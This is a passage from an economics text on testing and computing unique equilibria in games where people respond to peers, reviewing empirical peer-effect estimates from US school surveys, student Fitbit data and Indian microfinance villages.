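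### Testing for uniqueness from the bottom and the top

When actions are complements, a practical test of uniqueness is to repeat best responses from the lowest profile and again from the highest. Every equilibrium lies between the two runs. If best responses are continuous, the equilibrium is unique exactly when the runs have the same limit.

The test can succeed where simple sufficient conditions fail. Suppose identical households each adopt with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(2.5 − 6N)), where N is the probability with which they expect their neighbours to adopt. The strength of influence is 6, above the limit of 4 for a contraction, and the average payoff from adopting alone is −2.5, below the limit of −2 in *When the Norm is Wrong*. The two runs nevertheless meet:

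| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.971 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.964 |
| 10 | 0.252 | 0.964 |
| 15 | 0.423 | 0.964 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.964 |
| 25 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

A small step does not prove convergence. The lower run moves by only about 0.014 per round near 0.2, even though there is no equilibrium there. A program that stopped whenever a step was below 0.02 would report two equilibria instead of one. We can apply the stopping rule for contractions only if we know r. Here it is safer to continue until the two runs agree.

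In practice, the runs agree only up to a tolerance, such as one part in ten billion in the microfinance study. Every equilibrium must then lie in a tiny region, which is precise enough for a forecast. The result holds only for the parameter values tested, so a researcher who simulates a large subsidy should repeat the test with the subsidy in place.

With substitutes, applying the best-response map once reverses the order of profiles, but applying it twice preserves the order, so we can run the same test on the double map. *A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) shows that a game of substitutes is dominance solvable exactly when the double map has a single fixed point. The equilibrium is unique if the two runs meet, but it can still be unique if they don't. In the five-player game, one run stays at 0 and the other at 1, although ⅓ is the only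 equilibrium.

### Computing an equilibrium

An analyst can compute the equilibrium without simulating how players adjust. If everyone faces the same total and backward replies fall as it rises, bisection can find the total that equals the sum of the replies to it. For the three firms with unit costs of 10, 20 and 30 and the price 100 − X, the equilibrium total must be between 45 and 90. At the midpoint, 67.5, the replies add up to 37.5, so the equilibrium total is lower. At 56.25, they add up to 71.25, so it is higher. Each step halves the range, and twenty steps leave a range of less than 0.0001. With a thousand firms, each step requires a thousand replies, but the number of steps stays the same. If replies rise and then fall, as in contests, the same search works with players' shares of the total, as long as those shares fall as the total rises.

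Finding an equilibrium is much harder in general. Becker, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*, survey what computer scientists know. Their standard for an efficient method is polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Several results suggest that no such method exists for some large classes of games:

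- When players randomise over finitely many actions, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard with only two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, often because of a fixed-point theorem, but whose hardest members probably have no polynomial-time method.
- In congestion games, where drivers choose whole routes, a potential guarantees a pure equilibrium, but players may need exponentially many improving moves to reach one. Finding one is among the hardest problems in another class, PLS, which probably can't be solved in polynomial time either.
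- If each player can split her traffic between routes, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when delays rise linearly with traffic, provided that the delay functions can differ between players.

Congestion games have a separate total for each road, so searching over a single number no longer works. For games with finitely many actions and several totals, Becker and colleagues cite an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of players and actions but exponential in the number of totals. The problem becomes easy again when there are very many drivers and each has a negligible effect, because an equilibrium then minimises a convex function.

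A 2018 result by Yakov Babichenko applies to games in which players choose numbers and respond to one total. With n players, a suitable sequence of best responses reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than an amount proportional to ε by switching. The number of moves required is at most of order n × log n/ε², so halving the permitted gain roughly quadruples the bound.

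Becker and colleagues study citizens who each control an equal share of a public budget and divide it among projects. A citizen cares only about how much each project gets in total. Suppose three citizens want a park to get 20%, 50% and 90% of the budget, with the rest going to a library. In equilibrium, the first gives everything to the library, the third gives everything to the park, and the second splits her share equally, so the park gets half the budget. The first and third citizens would prefer a different division, but neither can move it any closer to the one they want.

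When there are many projects, each has its own total, but Becker and colleagues still find equilibria in polynomial time for several kinds of preferences. One method covers citizens who want to minimise the sum of the absolute gaps between the actual budget and their ideal one. Another covers citizens who want projects funded in fixed proportions, so that the project furthest behind determines their payoff. That case had been an open problem since 2023. These results depend on the form of the preferences and don't extend to all games with several totals.

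These methods assume that one computer knows everyone's payoffs. In Dong, Ramchurn and colleagues (2025), *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm in Aggregative Games for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, each robot knows only its own cost and exchanges messages with its neighbours. Its cost depends on its own position and the average position of all robots. In each round, a robot

1. takes a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates of the overall average;
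2. moves its planned position a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost, given that estimate;
3. adds the change in its planned position to the estimate and passes it on.

A separate controller steers the robot towards the planned position.

Dong and colleagues prove convergence under several assumptions. The weights each robot gives and the weights it receives must each add up to one. Mixing the estimates then never changes their sum, so their mean stays equal to the true average if each robot's first estimate is its own planned position. Possible positions must form closed, bounded and convex sets. Costs must be smooth, and marginal costs must respond to the average at a limited rate. The robots' mechanics must be linear and controllable, so that each robot can reach and hold its planned position.

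The most restrictive assumption about the game itself is strict monotonicity, which is Rosen's condition with equal weights. It ensures there is only one equilibrium, so the robots don't have to agree on which one to seek.

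## Do measured peer effects lie in the range where the equilibrium is unique?

When people respond to an average, the equilibrium is unique if each person changes their action by less than one unit for every unit the average changes. To check this condition in real groups, researchers must measure how strongly people respond to one another. They can't infer this just from friends behaving alike, because similar people become friends, and friends often share teachers, neighbourhoods and exposure to the same chance events.

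### The reflection problem

There is a further difficulty even if we ignore selection and shared luck. Suppose each pupil in a large class studies for

x_i + δ × (class average of x) + ρ × (class average of study time)

hours, where x_i is a characteristic such as her parents' schooling. The coefficient δ is the direct effect of her classmates' parents, who might help with homework. The coefficient ρ is the effect of her classmates' studying, and it is the one that must be below 1.

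If we average this equation over the class, average study time equals (1 + δ)/(1 − ρ) times the class average of x. Now compare three cases:

- ρ = 0 and δ = 1
- ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0
- ρ = 1.5 and δ = −2

In all three classes, each pupil's study time is x_i plus the class average of x. We can't tell from data on such classes whether pupils ignore one another's studying or respond to it too strongly for the theorem to apply. Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because a person and her mirror image move together, and someone who sees only their movements can't tell which one causes the other to move.

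Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed in 2009 that data on friends of friends can solve the problem. Suppose Ann's study hours depend on Ben's, Ben's depend on Carl's, and Ann has no link to Carl. If Carl's parents had more schooling, Carl would study more, then Ben would, and then Ann. Carl's parents can affect Ann only through Ben's studying, so the change in Ann's hours divided by the change in Ben's is ρ. If Carl's parents also affected Ben directly, both changes would be different, but their ratio would still be ρ.

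This method needs many pairs like Ann and Carl. A class where everyone is friends has none, and a close-knit group has few. The method also fails if people choose their friends for unobserved reasons that affect their own behaviour.

Tchuente simulates networks designed to make the problem severe. When he uses information only on direct friends, predicted behaviour explains at most 1.4% of the remaining variation in exposure, and the typical error in the estimated peer effect is between 6 and 360. When he adds the characteristics of people two links away, the explained share rises to at least 40% and the typical error falls to about 0.1.

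The three applications below make a stronger assumption, that friends' characteristics matter only through friends' actions. In the class example, this means δ = 0, which leaves ρ = 0.5 as the only possibility. Researchers can then also use the characteristics of direct friends to estimate ρ. But if friends' parents matter directly, the estimate of ρ will wrongly include their effect.

### American teenagers

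Boucher and colleagues use the AddHealth survey of 1994–95, in which American pupils in grades 7 to 12 named up to five male and five female friends. The sample covers more than 70,000 pupils in 134 schools. For each of ten activities, they estimate the CES exponent β, a spillover effect λ₁ and a conformity effect λ₂. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ is the slope of the best response, and their uniqueness theorem requires it to be between 0 and 1.

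To avoid the reflection problem, they predict each pupil's behaviour from characteristics such as age, sex and mother's education, and calculate the norm from the friends' predicted behaviour. They use the 14–15% of pupils who named no friends to separate conformity from spillovers, because a pupil who conforms puts less weight on her own circumstances. If λ₂ is 0.34, for example, her mother's education affects her behaviour only 66% as much as it would affect that of a pupil without friends.

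| Activity | Spillovers λ₁ | Conformity λ₂ | Sum | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 371.8 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| Self-esteem | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 22.3 |
| Risky behaviour | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.8 |
| Exercise | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 8.1 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Fighting | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 73.5 |
| Smoking | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
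| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| Trouble at school | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 | −386.0 |

All ten sums are below 1, and only the sum for smoking is close to it. The estimates of β suggest that pupils follow their highest-achieving friends when it comes to grades and their best-behaved friends when it comes to getting into trouble at school. The article's text says that the least active friends matter most for fighting, but the estimated β of 73.5 implies that the most active friends do.

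The smoking estimate is not clearly below 1. Its two parts have standard errors of 0.09 and 0.04, so if the errors are independent, a sum slightly above 1 is within two standard errors of the estimate. Boucher and colleagues also estimate a simpler model that doesn't separate the two effects and leaves out pupils without friends. In that model, the slope for smoking is 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is more clearly below 1.

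The same change affects drinking much more. Its slope falls from 0.59 to 0.09, and β rises from 0.4 to 4.3, so the most important friends shift from those who drink least to those who drink most. Both slopes are in the range for uniqueness, but the size of the effect depends on how the model treats pupils without friends.

The theorem also requires that everyone would choose a positive amount if the norm were zero. The fitted model does not meet this requirement for some pupils. Boucher and colleagues add 1 to every outcome, so a non-smoker has an outcome of 1. If her friends' norm is 3, the smoking equation implies she would choose 1 − 0.86 × 3 = −1.58 at a norm of zero.

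For most of the activities, the contraction theorem fills this gap, because a norm with β of at least 1 never moves by more than the largest change in a friend's action. When β is between 0 and 1, the norm can move by more than that, and how much more depends on the range of outcomes. If pupils report smoking on a scale from 0 to 6, the smoking norm can move by at most about 1.15 units for each unit change in friends' smoking, which happens when roughly half of a pupil's friends are at each end of the scale. The product 0.86 × 1.15 is about 0.99, just below 1, so the equilibrium is unique. For drinking, the product is about 0.78 on the same scale.

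### Steps, sleep and grades

Tchuente studies participants in NetHealth, a project that recorded students' friendships in repeated surveys, their steps and sleep with Fitbits, and their grades. He combines eight waves of data and estimates how each outcome responds to friends' outcomes under several aggregators. The table gives the estimates that use information from beyond direct friends, with standard errors in brackets:

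| Exposure | Steps | Sleep | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES norm | −0.064 (0.020) | −0.007 (0.012) | 0.046 (0.039) |
| Smooth maximum | −0.013 (0.004) | 0.131 (0.120) | 0.126 (0.085) |
| Median | 0.074 (0.081) | −0.131 (0.161) | 0.143 (0.153) |
| 75 per cent quantile | 0.120 (0.075) | 0.340 (0.165) | 0.026 (0.192) |

A student takes an estimated 64 fewer steps when her friends' CES norm rises by 1,000, or 94 fewer with information only on direct friends. The effect on steps is positive but not statistically significant under the two quantile norms in the table. The sign of the effect on sleep also depends on the aggregator.

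All of these slopes are far below 1 in absolute value, which guarantees a unique equilibrium for the smooth maximum and the quantiles. The theorem of Boucher and colleagues doesn't apply to the CES norm for steps, because β is 0.18 and the best response falls as the norm rises. Tchuente's bound for positive actions still guarantees uniqueness if the most active student takes at most 28 times as many steps as the least active, which is plausible for average daily steps.

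One estimate is too imprecise to show whether the condition for uniqueness holds. When Tchuente models students as responding to their friends' median sleep and uses information only on direct friends, the estimated slope is −0.55 with a standard error of 0.38. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 0.2, and the condition fails for slopes below −1.

The standard errors also leave out a more basic uncertainty, which is whether the assumptions behind the estimates hold. Tchuente predicts friends' behaviour only from their sex and how much they wore their Fitbits. For grades, he sets Fitbit wear to 100 for everyone, so only sex varies. The estimates for grades therefore assume that having more male friends affects a student's grades only through those friends' own grades. Tchuente presents the application as an illustration of his method, and it is better evidence that the choice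 of aggregator matters than that peer effects are small.

### Microfinance in Indian villages

In 2006, researchers surveyed villages in the Indian state of Karnataka before a lender began offering small loans there. *When the Norm is Wrong* uses data on 6,733 households in 29 of these villages. Of these households, 17.4% later took part in the loan program. Two households are linked if either reported visiting the other. The average household has 5.75 links, the most connected has 48, and 9.3% have none.

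Adoption is a yes-or-no choice, so its probability follows a curve instead of a straight line. The exact proportions that cause the reflection problem in the class example therefore no longer hold. The study identifies the peer effects from differences in neighbours' characteristics, such as the number of rooms in their homes, and in the number of links.

The strength of influence on a household with d links is s = θ₂ + θ₁ × d, where θ₂ measures conformity and θ₁ is the spillover per link, which the study calls complementarity. The estimates depend on whether the norm must be an average:

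| | β estimated | Average imposed |
|---|---|---|
| β | 491.5 | 1 |
| Complementarity θ₁ | 0.053 | 0.180 |
| Conformity θ₂ | 2.06 | 1.54 |
| s for a household with average links | 2.37 | 2.57 |
| Fewest links at which s exceeds 4 | 37 | 14 |

With a β of 491.5, the norm is practically the maximum across neighbours, so a household follows the neighbour most likely to adopt. If the true norm were an average, a difference in fit this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on the model also suggests that the first few adopting neighbours matter more than later ones. Imposing an average more than triples complementarity but changes the total influence on an average household by only about 9%.

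The simple tests don't show that the equilibrium is unique at these estimates. The estimates exceed the limit of 1 on s because θ₂ alone is twice that, and they exceed the limit of 4 for households with 37 or more links. Many households probably also fail the test that requires them to have a chance above 12% of adopting when they expect no neighbour to adopt. For example, a household with an average number of links and a 17% chance of adopting fails this test if any neighbour's chance is above about 19%.

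The study's more general condition also fails, but only for some of the best-connected households. Players respond too strongly to satisfy the standard sufficient conditions, yet iterating best responses from the lowest and highest actions still leads to a single equilibrium.

Social influence is strong in this unique equilibrium. The study simulates a small budget of subsidies, divided among households to maximise adoption. Adoption rises by 10.9 percentage points, because a few well-connected households set the norm for many others. It would rise by only about a third of a point if neighbours didn't react, and by 1.9 points if the norm were assumed to be an average. The study also checks whether the equilibrium is unique with the subsidies in place.

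These results depend heavily on how the model treats households that have no links and so don't interact with others. These households adopt less often than the rest, and the main model gives them a separate constant. Without this constant, the estimate of β moves from almost a maximum to the minimum, θ₁ rises to 0.42 and θ₂ falls to −0.73. The influence s is then negative for households with one link and exceeds 4 for those with 12 or more. The study's argument for including the constant is convincing, because without it the conformity term would pick up the difference between isolated households and the rest.

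The study also divides the villages into four groups by caste composition and wealth. Uniqueness fails at the estimates for some of these groups. For example, when latrine ownership measures wealth, θ₂ is 4.0 and θ₁ is 0.35 in the poorer villages where caste is more homogeneous, so s exceeds 4 for every household with a link. But the standard error of θ₂ is 2.2, so much weaker influence is also plausible. When beds measure wealth instead, the estimates for the corresponding group imply that households with one or two links respond negatively to their neighbours. Iterating from both ends is then not a valid test, because actions aren't complements for every household.

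The study infers from the strong estimates in several groups that multiple equilibria are likely. But as the pooled villages show, that inference isn't supported just because a sufficient condition for uniqueness fails.

### Estimators that assume the answer

Some estimates can't provide evidence on uniqueness because the method rules out strong interactions in advance. Xu, who studies college attendance, requires λ to be below 1 at every parameter value the estimator may consider. He finds significant positive peer effects, but his method couldn't have found effects outside that range.

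Xu defends the assumption by citing earlier studies of school performance, cheating, church attendance and other youth behaviour, in which the effect of friends is well below 1. He names tobacco, alcohol and marijuana use as exceptions, since friends are a main influence on it. The results of Boucher and colleagues fit this view for smoking, which has the largest slope of their ten activities.

The assumption also makes statistical inference possible. Xu's data come from only three school networks, and within each network every student's choice may depend on everyone else's. If influence fades with distance, the choices of students who are far apart are nearly independent, so a large network provides much more information than a single observation. Otherwise, the 831 students might provide little more information than three observations would. Because the equilibrium is unique, Xu also doesn't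 need a rule for selecting one.

Boucher and colleagues and Tchuente don't need this assumption. They estimate the best-response equation directly from friends' actual behaviour, and that equation holds in every equilibrium, so they don't have to solve the game or know which equilibrium people are in. The spillover estimates for risky behaviour, fighting and drinking are negative, so the search wasn't restricted to the range in which the uniqueness theorem was stated. These estimates are therefore better evidence of moderate interactions than Xu's, if the assumptions about friends' characteristics and the choice of friends are correct.

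The microfinance study's estimator finds adoption probabilities and parameters that are consistent with each other, and it can arrive at parameters for which the equilibrium isn't unique. But the theorem that justifies its standard errors assumes uniqueness. If some groups of villages do have several equilibria, as the estimates suggest, the theorem doesn't apply to those estimates. Even when the equilibrium is unique for each set of parameters, several combinations of parameters and probabilities can be consistent, and the estimator has to choose the one that fits best.

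Some alternative methods allow several equilibria. *When the Norm is Wrong* describes one by Bajari and co-authors, who compute all the equilibria of a game and estimate how often players select each one. This works for a few firms in a market but becomes infeasible as the number of players grows. Another method is to estimate each household's probability of adopting directly from the choices of similar households, and use it as the neighbours' expectation. This requires only that the data come from a single equilibrium. In a village network, however, a household's probability depends on everyone's characteristics and links, so there are too few comparable households.

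Bisin, Moro and Topa's study of teenage smoking also allows several equilibria. In a 2025 paper, Volpe lets the strength and direction of influence differ between types of people and shows that the model can have several equilibria or a single unstable one.

Separate constants for each school or village can also hide multiple equilibria. Researchers include them to account for shared circumstances, such as a good teacher or a new road. Suppose two identical villages have the adoption rule p = Λ(−3 + 6p), and one has settled at 7% and the other at 93%. A model with an influence of 3 instead of 6 fits both shares exactly with constants of −2.8 for the first village and −0.2 for the second. At an influence of 3, each village has only one equilibrium, so a researcher would conclude that the villages have different private motives. The researcher could discover the mistake only from differences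 between households within the villages.
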